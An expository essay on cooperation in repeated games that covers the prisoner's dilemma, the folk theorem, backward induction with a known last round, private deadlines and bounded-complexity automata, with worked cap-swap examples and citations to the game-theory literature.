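# Cooperation among rational agents with limited reasoning, power and lifetimes

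## The case for cooperation and the limits of real agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its agents can be people, firms, governments, animals, computer programs or anything else that chooses between actions and prefers some results to others. A standard argument in game theory is that agents who care only about their own payoffs can often do better by cooperating. They can secure this gain without any goodwill towards each other if they meet repeatedly, have reputations to protect or can make binding agreements.

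Textbook versions of the argument for cooperation usually assume agents who can reason without limit and will always meet again. Real agents miscalculate and forget, control only part of what happens to them, and eventually stop existing. It isn't obvious that the argument still holds without those assumptions, or that every one of these limits weakens it.

### A trade that can fail

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Swapping raises the caps' total value to their owners from 2 to 6, though nobody has made a new cap. That increase is the gain from cooperation, and ordinary trade consists largely of exchanges that produce similar gains.

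If there is no shop counter, Bill and Rose must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hand over a cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Someone who keeps a cap and also receives one ends up with 1 + 3 = 4, and the other is left with nothing. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

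If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 4 by keeping his and 3 by giving it. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it. Either way, he gets 1 more by keeping his cap. Rose faces the same choice, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by handing them over.

A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two arrested accomplices to explain it to an audience of psychologists.

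Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash introduced the idea in a one-page paper in 1950, as Giocoli (2017) recounts in *Nash Equilibrium*. If both players cooperate and get 3 each, either can get 4 by defecting. If only one defects, the other can raise their own payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect and get 1 each, a player who switches to cooperation alone drops to 0. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in their game because they doubted that equilibria were the natural "solutions" to games.

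More intelligence would not help Bill and Rose, because the argument for keeping the cap is correct and requires each of them to know only their own payoffs. A promise wouldn't help either, since each would still gain 1 by breaking it. Acting in turn doesn't help, as in the philosopher David Hume's example of two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. The one whose corn ripens tomorrow won't help today because he expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is in, so both lose their harvests. The problem is harder without a court, which could solve it by imposing a fine of 2 for breaking the promise. The fine would cut the payoff from lone defection from 4 to 2, below the 3 from an honest swap.

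### Meeting again

Suppose Bill and Rose face the same choice every week, with fresh caps. Rose can now base next week's choice on what Bill does today. She can adopt a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until Bill defects and then defecting every week after that.

Whether this threat works on Bill depends on how much he cares about later weeks. Game theorists measure this with a discount factor d, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on the next round relative to this one. With d = 0.8, a payoff of 3 next week counts as 2.4 today, and the same payoff the week after counts as 1.92.

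If Rose plays the trigger strategy and Bill always cooperates, he gets 3 every week:

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1−d)

If he defects today he gets 4 once. From then on Rose keeps her caps, and the best he can do is keep his own and take 1 a week:

4 + d + d² + … = 4 + d/(1−d)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1−d) ≥ 4 + d/(1−d). Multiplying both sides by 1−d gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, so **d ≥ 1/3**. Bill gains 1 now by defecting but loses 2 in every later week, so cooperating is better for him only if he cares enough about the later weeks for the losses to outweigh the gain. Defecting later instead doesn't change this condition, because the future looks the same from every week.

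| Discount factor d | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 1/3 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.45 | 5.45 | 4.82 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 13.00 |

The threshold is low enough that an agent can value next week at less than half of this week and still have reason to cooperate. It depends on these payoffs, though, and a bigger temptation or a milder punishment would raise it.

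Rose's threat is credible. Once both sides have switched to defection, each is giving the best reply to the other, so she has no reason to back down alone. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit James Friedman with the general result. If some outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the single game, sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome by threatening to fall back on the equilibrium for ever. Nash had seen the special case long before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his comments on a draft of Flood's report described the trigger strategy and noted that it is an equilibrium when the number of rounds is indefinite.

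The best-known generalisation is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. It applies to any average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of play and that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. If the players discount the future little enough, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields those payoffs.

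In the cap game, Rose can hold Bill to 1 by never giving him anything, and he can do the same to her. Weekly swaps therefore qualify, at 3 each, and so does taking turns, where one gives and the other keeps, for an average of 2 each. A lopsided arrangement also qualifies, in which Bill gives every week and Rose gives only two weeks in three, so that he averages 2 and she averages 3⅓. With a discount factor of d = 0.7, this is an equilibrium if any departure from the pattern triggers permanent defection. Bill is being exploited, but he would lose more by refusing to give. Defecting every week from the start also remains an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor.

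The folk theorem therefore shows that self-interested agents can sometimes cooperate without a court, but it gives no grounds for predicting that they will. Something else, such as a custom, a conversation or a lucky start, has to bring Bill and Rose to weekly swaps and keep them out of the worse arrangements that the theorem also allows.

### A life that ends at an unknown time

Assuming an endless series of meetings is more reasonable for mortal agents than it sounds, because the discount factor has two mathematically equivalent readings. *Infinitely Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, explains that the agent may care more about the near term than the long term, or may care about both equally but face a fixed chance in each round that the game will end.

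Real agents usually have both reasons to discount, and the two discount factors multiply. Suppose Bill values a guaranteed payoff next week at 0.9 of the same payoff today, and each week the chance that he and Rose both live to meet again is 0.5. Next week's payoff is then worth d = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of today's, which is above the 1/3 that the trigger strategy requires. They can therefore sustain cooperation in equilibrium even though they expect to meet only twice on average. With the same patience, the chance of another meeting could fall to about 0.37 before the trigger strategy stopped working.

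The result depends on whether 0.5 is the chance that Bill and Rose both last the week or the chance that each does. If each had an independent 0.5 chance, the chance that both would be there next time would be only 0.25. The discount factor would then be 0.225, and defection would be the better choice.

A pair who know that they will meet exactly twice expect the same number of meetings as the coin-tossing pair, but they defect both times. In the second meeting they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the first meeting can change that, so they defect then as well. (Game theorists call this way of solving a game from its end "backward induction".) Fudenberg and Maskin raise the problem themselves, noting that "economic agents often have finite lives" and that a fixed, known end can leave far fewer equilibria than the folk theorem would suggest. Cooperation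 fails in this example because the pair know which meeting will be their last. The coin-tossing pair always have some chance of another meeting, so defecting always puts future cooperation at risk.

Real creatures, however, do not face the same risk of death at every age forever. A shopkeeper and a customer can work out that they will never make more than a trillion deals, since neither will live a thousand years. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed that such an upper limit is enough to start the backward reasoning, as long as it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A known decline in the chance of survival has the same effect once it takes the discount factor permanently below the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this requires a lot of the shopkeeper and customer, who must each compute the exact day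 on which their future dealings stop being worth protecting and be sure that the other has done the same. This is a fair reply for ordinary people, but it doesn't apply to agents who can do the calculation.

### Ideal maximisers and bounded agents

An agent of that kind is an ideal maximiser, which always finds and takes the action with the highest expected payoff without using any time or computation. Expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20 has an expected payoff of 5 euros.

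Herbert Simon spent much of his career studying how much the classical model requires of an agent. His 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, lists the requirements. The agent must know every alternative open to it and know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. It must be certain how it values those consequences, now and later, and be able to compare them on a single scale, however different they are.

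Assuming that agents reason "at no cost" is also a large idealization. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what the person already knows, so the theory requires them to calculate it, even when the calculation would cost more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Savage's suspicion that a theory that accounted for the cost of thinking would run into paradox.

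Simon's alternative was bounded rationality. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon aimed to describe rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. One such behaviour is satisficing, which means searching only until something good enough turns up. For example, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it, without estimating every offer that might come. Chess players do something similar when they look for a clearly winning line. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, where sixteen moves can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways, and found that a selective search needed to examine fewer than 100 of them.

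A bounded agent pursues its own payoff with limited memory, computation or time for reasoning. Some economists model it as a maximiser whose payoff falls the more it thinks, while others have it follow a simple rule or a small machine called a finite automaton. Simon preferred to model the agent's actual search, since working out how much to think about a decision can be harder than making it.

Bounded reasoning is one of four limits that bear on the case for cooperation. The others are:

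- **Limited power.** An agent can reward and punish others only so far, and cannot simply impose the outcome it wants. Bill's calculation changes if Rose is too weak to withhold her caps, or if he can take them by force.
- **Partial control of the environment.** Results depend on weather, accidents and strangers as well as on the players. If Bill and Rose swap by post, a lost parcel looks just like a betrayal, and under a trigger strategy one lost parcel can end the arrangement for good.
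- **A finite horizon.** The horizon is the number of rounds an agent expects still to play. It may be known, uncertain or endless, and the coin-tossing pair show how much turns on which it is.

At least one of these four limits can help self-interested agents cooperate, so agents with all four need not cooperate least. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008), a survey of work on the border of the two fields, describes results in which limits on memory make near-complete cooperation an equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where players with enough memory would defect throughout. Too little memory can also hurt cooperation, since an agent that cannot remember a betrayal cannot punish it. Weakness may also both help and hurt, since weak agents are less able to punish betrayal but also less able to seize by force what cooperation would have shared.

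## Two perfect reasoners and a known last round

Suppose Bill and Rose will face the cap swap exactly 100 times. Both are ideal maximisers, and both this fact and the number of rounds are common knowledge. They value every round equally (d = 1). Each would get 300 if both cooperated throughout, but the standard result is that both defect in every round and get 100 each.

### Reasoning back from round 100

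Comparing whole strategies would take far too long, since a strategy must specify a move for every possible history of play. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, cites a count of over two billion strategies per player in a five-round game. Backward induction avoids this comparison by starting from the last round.

1. Nothing follows round 100, so it is the single game again. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both defect and get 1 each, and this holds after any history, friendly or hostile.
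2. In round 99 each knows that the final round will bring 1 whatever happens now. That adds 1 to every payoff, so mutual cooperation is worth 4 each, mutual defection 2 each, and a lone defection 5 to the defector and 1 to the victim. Defecting still pays 1 more, so both defect.
3. In round 98 the last two rounds will bring 2 whatever happens now. Adding 2 to every payoff changes nothing about which action is better.
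4. The same step works in every earlier round. In round 1 the amount to add is 99. Mutual cooperation would give 102 each and mutual defection gives 100 each, but each player still does 1 better by defecting.

Each step back from the last round requires the players to know more about each other. In round 100 Bill need only be rational. In round 99 he must also know that Rose will be rational in round 100, and in round 98 he must know that she will know in round 99 that he will be rational in round 100. By round 1 this chain has 99 links, and common knowledge of rationality provides a chain of any length.

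This procedure produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that is in equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. An ordinary (Nash) equilibrium meets a weaker requirement and can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Such empty threats might seem able to keep Bill and Rose cooperating.

Two perfect reasoners who know which round is last can't cooperate in equilibrium. Suppose some equilibrium included cooperation, and the last cooperative move was Bill's, in round 60. From round 61 both players defect, and he gets 1 a round. If he instead defected from round 60 on, he would get 1 more in round 60 and at least 1 in each later round, because a defector never gets less than 1. He would gain by deviating, so this was not an equilibrium. Rasmusen gives a similar proof that every Nash equilibrium has defection in every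 round the players actually reach. According to Neyman's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the same is true if the players can coordinate their moves through outside signals (a "correlated equilibrium").

Constant defection is still not the best reply to every strategy. Against a trigger strategy it earns 4 + 99 = 103, while cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last earns 297 + 4 = 301. Two players who both follow trigger strategies get 300 each, so either could gain only 1 by deviating. John Nash noted this in 1950 when commenting on Flood and Dresher's 100-round experiment. *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow of the Future* (Skyrms, 2022) quotes his comment that constant defection is the true equilibrium but that trigger strategies are "very nearly at equilibrium".

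The economist Roy Radner later made "very nearly" precise. In an epsilon-equilibrium, no player can raise their average payoff by more than a small amount, epsilon. A gain of 1 over 100 rounds is 0.01 a round, so players who ignore gains of that size can cooperate to the end. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, point out that a small gain on average may be a large one in total. It may also be large relative to the payoffs still available. In round 100, for example, the choice is between 3 and 4. A stricter version of Radner's idea averages the gain over only the remaining rounds. Players who ignore gains of up to 0.05 a round can then cooperate while at least 20 rounds remain, and they end with 262 each, most of the 300 they would get by cooperating throughout. Ideal maximisers ignore no gain, so neither version lets them cooperate.

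Binding commitments would also help. If Rose could bind herself to the trigger strategy before Bill chose his own, he would cooperate for 99 rounds and betray her in the last. She would get 297 and he would get 301. Rasmusen notes that the order matters, because if both commit at the same moment, they again defect in every round.

### The chain store

The economist Reinhard Selten applied the same reasoning to a game where many people find it harder to accept. A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to enter the market. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war. Suppose the chain earns 5 in a town where the rival stays out, 2 if it shares the market and 0 in a price war, while the rival earns 1 by staying out, 2 from sharing and 0 in a price war.

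Every rival enters and the chain never fights, even though a single early price war that deterred the other 19 rivals would leave the chain with 95, against 40 from sharing everywhere. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rival to deter, so it will share and the rival will enter. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot deter the twentieth rival, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

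In this game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection give different answers. "The chain always fights and no rival ever enters" is a Nash equilibrium worth 100 to the chain, because no rival tests the threat. Backward induction rules it out because the chain would not carry out the threat.

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called the conflict between this reasoning and plausible behaviour "disturbing", and thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. Rasmusen thinks the most successful answer has been to assume the rivals are slightly unsure what kind of chain they face.

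### What Rose should think if Bill cooperates

The backward induction argument that Bill should defect in round 1 depends on a prediction of what Rose would do if he cooperated. That prediction assumes common knowledge of rationality. But the argument also implies that an ideal maximiser never cooperates, so if Bill cooperated, Rose would have seen something that this common knowledge rules out.

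Rose might dismiss Bill's cooperation in round 1 as a mistake and keep defecting. Or she might guess that he is following a trigger-like strategy that forgives her first defection, in which case her best response is to cooperate for most of the game. Cooperating in round 1 lowers Bill's payoff by 1. If Rose responds by cooperating in round 2, he can defect in that round and get 4 instead of 1. So if he thinks the chance of that response is above one in three, cooperating in round 1 is rational, and the claim that no rational player would do it is false.

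Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, were among the first to question the argument on such grounds. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies after someone had left the predicted path. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, uses a particular game to argue that rationality cannot remain common belief throughout every possible course of play. If that belief can lapse, departing from backward induction may be rational, even if everyone believed in everyone's rationality at the start.

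Robert Aumann replied with a theorem, published in 1995, about games in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. He proved that if it is common knowledge that each player would choose rationally at every point in the game, including points the player knows they will never reach, then play must follow the backward-induction path. The critics object to this assumption because it fixes in advance how Rose would behave after a surprise.

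Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls the critics' argument unsound, but also shows that for one much-discussed game he doesn't need the disputed assumption. In the version that Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, describes, Ann has a stack of $2 and a stack of $1 in front of her. She can take the larger stack, which ends the game and leaves Bob the smaller, or pass both to him, and an umpire adds $2 after every pass. If the game allows three moves, the possible endings are:

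| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ann passes at move 3 | 3 | 6 |

Under backward induction, Ann takes the $2 at once. Aumann's 1998 proof assumes only that it is common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach. Suppose play could get as far as move 3 and no further under this assumption. When Bob passed at move 2, he would have known that Ann was about to take $4 and leave him $3, even though he could have taken $4 himself. So play cannot get to move 3, and a similar argument rules out move 2.

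Bill and Rose move simultaneously, so neither of Aumann's theorems strictly covers them, but the same reasoning works in their game. If either player could ever cooperate without contradicting common knowledge of rationality, there would be a last round in which this was possible. A player who cooperated in that round would know that both would defect in every later round. By defecting from that round on instead, the player would gain 1 more immediately and get at least as much later, however the other player reacted to the surprise. Cooperating would therefore be irrational, so common knowledge of rationality rules out cooperation in every round.

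For agents who have this common knowledge, the result of 100 each looks secure. The critics have a stronger case about agents who have anything less. Unlike knowledge in Aumann's sense, beliefs can be wrong, and Brandenburger shows that a small gap in belief is enough to change how the game is played. Suppose Ann expects Bob to pass at move 2 because she thinks he gives even odds to her passing again at move 3. Passing would then be worth 4.5 to him on average, against the 4 he could take. So she passes at move 1, intending to take the $4 when the stacks come back. Both players are rational and each believes that the other is, but they lack common knowledge of rationality because Ann thinks Bob has doubts about her.

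The philosopher J. H. Sobel reached a similar position on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993). He argued that the paradox holds if the premises cover what players would do and know after cooperating, and that its lessons for "ordinary imperfect players are limited".

### A second equilibrium in the last round

The induction also depends on the prisoner's dilemma having only one equilibrium when played once, which is not true of many other games. Because of this, nothing that happens in round 99 can affect what happens in round 100.

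Suppose Bill and Rose can also work together on a job that needs two people. It pays 2.5 each if both turn up. If only one does, both get nothing. Bill's payoff again comes first.

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects | Rose works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Bill defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bill works** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium of the single game, since either player could get 4 by defecting. Mutual defection still is, and so is working together, because anyone who leaves the job alone drops from 2.5 to 0. (There is a third equilibrium in which both choose at random between defecting and working, but the example doesn't need it.)

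Now Rose and Bill play twice. They agree to cooperate in the first round and work together in the second, but if either breaks the agreement in the first round, both will defect in the second. Keeping to the plan gives each player 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, while defecting in the first round gives 4 + 1 = 5, so each prefers to cooperate even though both know exactly when the game ends. The threat is also credible in the sense of subgame perfection, because once Bill expects Rose to defect in round 2, his best reply is to defect too.

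Over 100 rounds, the same plan gives each player 299.5, from 99 rounds of cooperation and one of joint work. It works because a defector gains 1 by defecting but loses 1.5 in the last round. If joint work yielded only 1.8 each, one round of it would not be enough to sustain cooperation, but two rounds at the end would, because a defector would then lose 1.6.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved the general result, a folk theorem for games with a known end. Each player must have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the single game. With three or more players, it must also be possible to punish one without punishing another in exactly the same way. Any feasible payoffs above the minimum that the others can force on each player are then approximately the average payoffs of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, if the game is long enough. (With discounting, the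 discount factor must also be close to 1.)

Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that one player with two equilibrium payoffs can be enough to start a chain in which disciplining one player makes it possible to discipline the next. In his three-player example, only player 3 has two such payoffs, worth 2 and 3. The prospect of losing the better one can induce player 3 to make a move that lowers its immediate payoff shortly before the end. While player 3 makes that move, player 2's equilibrium payoff is 1 instead of 2, so the group can discipline player 2, and then player 1 in the same way. Without discounting, the group needs at least 5 rounds to discipline player 2 and at least 19 to discipline player 1. Any player whom no such chain reaches gets the single-game payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the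 game. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, no chain can start, so both players get that payoff.

Benoît and Krishna conclude that cooperation depends on whether the late rounds of the game contain a large enough threat, and that an endless future is neither necessary nor sufficient. In their example of an endless prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. If the discount factor starts close to 1 but falls towards 1/2, the only equilibrium is constant defection. If the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, cooperation becomes possible.

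However, these threats work only if both players treat the punishment as settled. Suppose Bill defects in the first of the two rounds. Carrying out the punishment would leave him and Rose each 1.5 worse off, so if they could talk before the second round, both would prefer to forget the defection and do the job. If Bill foresees this, he defects in the first round and gets 4 + 2.5 = 6.5.

### Not quite knowing the length

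If the players have only the two original actions, they can cooperate only if they are uncertain which round is last. Even then, as Kavka observed, if an upper limit on the number of rounds is common knowledge, the backward reasoning can start from that limit.

Each player can, however, know a round by which the game must end even when no such limit is common knowledge. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes a way to arrange this. The experimenter tells one player the true number of rounds and the other a number 5 lower, and neither knows which they have received. If Bill hears 100, either the game lasts 100 rounds and Rose heard 95, or it lasts 105 and she heard 105. He is certain that it ends by round 105. But if Rose heard 105, she has to allow for a game of 110 rounds, in which Bill heard 110 and is allowing for 115. Each further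 step of reasoning about what the other player thinks raises the limit by 5, so no limit is common knowledge. Constant defection remains a subgame-perfect outcome, but so does cooperation up to the second-last round.

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, proved that a far smaller gap suffices. Call the number of rounds T. His result holds under conditions that come very close to common knowledge of T:

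- The players always know T to within some fixed number of rounds.
- With probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, they know T exactly, and the chain of "each knows that the other knows" holds for about εT steps.
- T differs from its expected value by an exponentially small amount.

For a game of about 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, both players would know the exact length 99% of the time. Their knowledge of each other's knowledge would run ten levels deep, but backward induction from round 1,000 needs 999 levels. Neyman showed that departures this slight from common knowledge of the length allow subgame-perfect equilibria that approximate any feasible payoffs above each player's guaranteed minimum. In the cap game, these include payoffs of almost 3 a round, compared with 1 under exact common knowledge. Like the folk theorem, the result shows only which payoffs are possible.

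### Private deadlines

Common knowledge is naturally lacking when people know their own plans but not their partner's. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, models two partners who each learn their own last round before play starts. The game ends when either leaves. Leaving dates are random, and a date that hasn't fallen before a given round has probability 1 − δ of falling in that round. Players do not otherwise discount future payoffs.

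Salmi's game is the same as the cap game, apart from a constant added to every payoff, when cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Suppose first that the two leaving dates are independent. Each player cooperates until the other defects or their own last round arrives, then defects. This is an equilibrium if and only if **δ² ≥ 1/3**.

Both partners survive any given round with probability δ², so this threshold is the same as in the endless game, where neither knows when they will leave. Privately knowing one's own deadline therefore doesn't harm cooperation here, but cooperation would collapse if both deadlines were public.

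To see why, suppose Bill knows that round 50 is his last. He could gain 1 by defecting in round 49. But if he cooperates and Rose's own deadline is later than round 50, she will cooperate in round 50, and he can then defect and get 4 instead of 1. The chance that her deadline is later is δ². With δ = 0.9, defecting in round 49 would give him a certain gain of 1 but an expected loss of 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so he cooperates. Rose can't foresee his defection in round 50, but over a long partnership one bad round lowers her total payoff only slightly.

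Partners may also have the same reason to leave, such as the end of a project that employs them both. Salmi therefore assumes that the two deadlines are identical with probability α and independent otherwise. As α rises, Bill becomes more confident in round 49 that round 50 is Rose's last round too. If it is, she will defect then whatever he does now. With these payoffs, the simple trigger strategies fail once α reaches 1/2, however long the partnership is likely to last.

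Cooperation can still survive if both players use a subtler strategy. Each player cooperates until a fixed number of rounds before their own deadline, then chooses at random between cooperating and defecting, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent between the two. If Rose's deadline were close, she would probably have defected by now, so each time she cooperates, Bill gets more evidence that her deadline is later than his, which keeps it worthwhile for him to continue.

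Salmi proves that for any α below 1, average payoffs can come arbitrarily close to those of full cooperation if δ is close enough to 1. The proof excludes certain isolated values of α, which here include 2/3 and 8/9. At α = 1, both players are certain to share the deadline, so backward induction applies again and they defect throughout.

In one version of the model, a firm is about to close. If each worker learns the closing date with probability below 1, workers can keep helping each other in equilibrium until shortly before the end, even when almost all of them know the date. Announcing the date to the whole staff would make it common knowledge and remove the reason to help, so Salmi suggests that firms tell workers privately.

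The result requires a lasting chance that one's partner will stay longer than oneself. Salmi expects it may fail if deadlines become more synchronised over time, or if partners can work out each other's deadlines by waiting, because the period of random defection would then start earlier and could take up much of the game.

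## Two simple machines in the same game

Suppose Bill and Rose play the same 100 rounds through machines. Each chooses a machine before round 1, and the machines then play the whole game without further instructions. As before, the number of rounds is common knowledge, and Bill and Rose want the highest payoffs they can get. The only change is a limit on how complicated their machines can be.

Each machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. Each state has a move, either cooperate or defect. After each round, the machine goes to a state determined only by its current state and its partner's last move. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can play it.

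By this measure the trigger strategy is very simple. It needs two states, which Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls "friendly" and "punishment":

| State | Move | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Punishment |
| Punishment | Defect | Punishment | Punishment |

### Why a small machine cannot betray at the end

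Suppose Rose chooses the trigger machine and Bill chooses some machine with k states. Until Bill's machine defects, Rose's machine cooperates in every round, so his machine always receives the same signal. Each of its states therefore always leads to the same next state. Since it has only k states, it must return to an earlier state by round k + 1, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. It has already passed through every state in that cycle by round k. If none of those states defects, the machine will cooperate for the rest of the game. **A machine with k states must therefore defect for the first time by round k, or never.**

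If Bill's machine first defects in round t, he can get at most 3 in each earlier round, 4 in round t and 1 in each later round, for a total of 2t + 101. A machine with 99 states can first defect no later than round 99, which would give Bill at most 299. He gets 300 if his machine never defects. Choosing at random between machines doesn't help, since none of them earns more than 300. Two trigger machines are therefore in equilibrium. With 100 states, Bill's machine could wait until round 100 to defect, and he would end with 301.

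*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the range as at least 2 states and fewer than the number of rounds. The backward induction argument fails in this range because it relies on strategies that neither player can carry out, beginning with "cooperate for 99 rounds, then defect". A one-state machine can only always cooperate or always defect, and always defecting is better whatever the partner's machine does, so Bill and Rose would get 100 each instead of the 300 each they can get with two states.

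Two machines that always defect are still an equilibrium at any size. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, point out more generally that automata make cooperation possible without forcing players into it.

### More states than rounds

Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can survive even when both machines are far larger than they need to be to count to 100. His theorem applies to any whole number k and any game whose number of rounds, T, is large enough for that k. If the limit on each player's machine is between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation.

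If k = 3 and 1,000 rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply, each player in a 1,000-round game would average at least 2⅔ a round with limits anywhere from 10 states to a billion. Aumann and Sorin illustrate the scale with machines with 1,000,000 states in a game of 100 rounds.

The two-state trigger machine can't produce this result, because a partner with a million states can easily count to the last round. The players have to follow a pattern complicated enough to use up the spare states. Rubinstein compares its opening moves to "a password to heaven". The computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published a construction of this kind in 1994, which lecture slides from the University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* outline:

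1. Each player opens with a random string of moves, called a "business card".
2. The players spend the same number of rounds evening out any difference in score that the exchange of cards produced.
3. They cooperate for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Each plays back a string that combines the two cards, to prove that they still remember both. They cooperate where the cards match and defect where they differ.
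5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the game ends. Any departure from the pattern triggers permanent defection.

A small example shows why this stops Bill from betraying Rose at the end. Suppose the cards are 5 moves long, so the first two steps take 10 rounds. The other 90 rounds consist of five loops, each with 13 rounds of cooperation and 5 rounds of playing back the cards. Rose's card could be any of 32 strings, and Bill's machine needs a separate set of 18 states for each, because each requires a different playback. That makes 32 × 18 = 576 states, not counting those for the opening. The machine uses the same states in every loop, so its state doesn't show which loop it is in.

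To defect safely in the last loop, Bill's machine would have to count the loops. For any one of Rose's cards, this takes 90 states instead of 18. If the limit leaves no spare states, he can free the extra 72 only by giving up four other cards. He then has a 1 in 32 chance of meeting the card he can count with, which gains him 1 point. He also has a 4 in 32 chance of meeting a card he gave up, in which case he fails the first playback and loses about 124 points over the remaining four loops.

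The cards have to be random, because if Bill knew Rose's card in advance, his machine would need states for only that one card and would have plenty left for counting. The playback lowers both players' payoffs, because they both defect wherever their cards differ. In this example they average about 2.7 a round during the loops. In longer games they can cooperate for longer between playbacks and get closer to 3.

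Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, extended the result to other two-player games and to larger machines. As the game gets longer, both size limits must grow too, and neither can be smaller than the number of rounds. Only one of them has to be "subexponential", meaning that its logarithm becomes negligible compared with the number of rounds. Under these conditions, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach the full range that the folk theorem allows in an endless game.

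Halpern also reports Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's finding that if both machines have at least 2^(T−1) states, defection in every round is the only equilibrium. For 100 rounds, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ states.

This number is small when measured as computer memory, because a memory of b bits can be in 2^b different states. Counting to 100 takes 7 bits, a million states take 20 bits, and 2⁹⁹ states take 99 bits. Those 99 bits are enough to record every move the partner makes in the first 99 rounds, which a person could do with pencil and paper.

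Memory is only part of the limit, because most machines of that size follow rules that no short program could describe. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) cites a result by Lacôte, who measures strategies by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Players can sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated game if and only if one player's strategy has a program substantially shorter than the number of rounds. On either measure, the theorems apply best to simple players in very long games, and they give little reason to expect cooperation between two ordinary computers that play 100 rounds.

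### Other limits on reasoning

In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass object instead that patterns which need such large automata cannot explain why people cooperate. They propose letting players use any program but lowering their payoffs according to the computing resources it uses.

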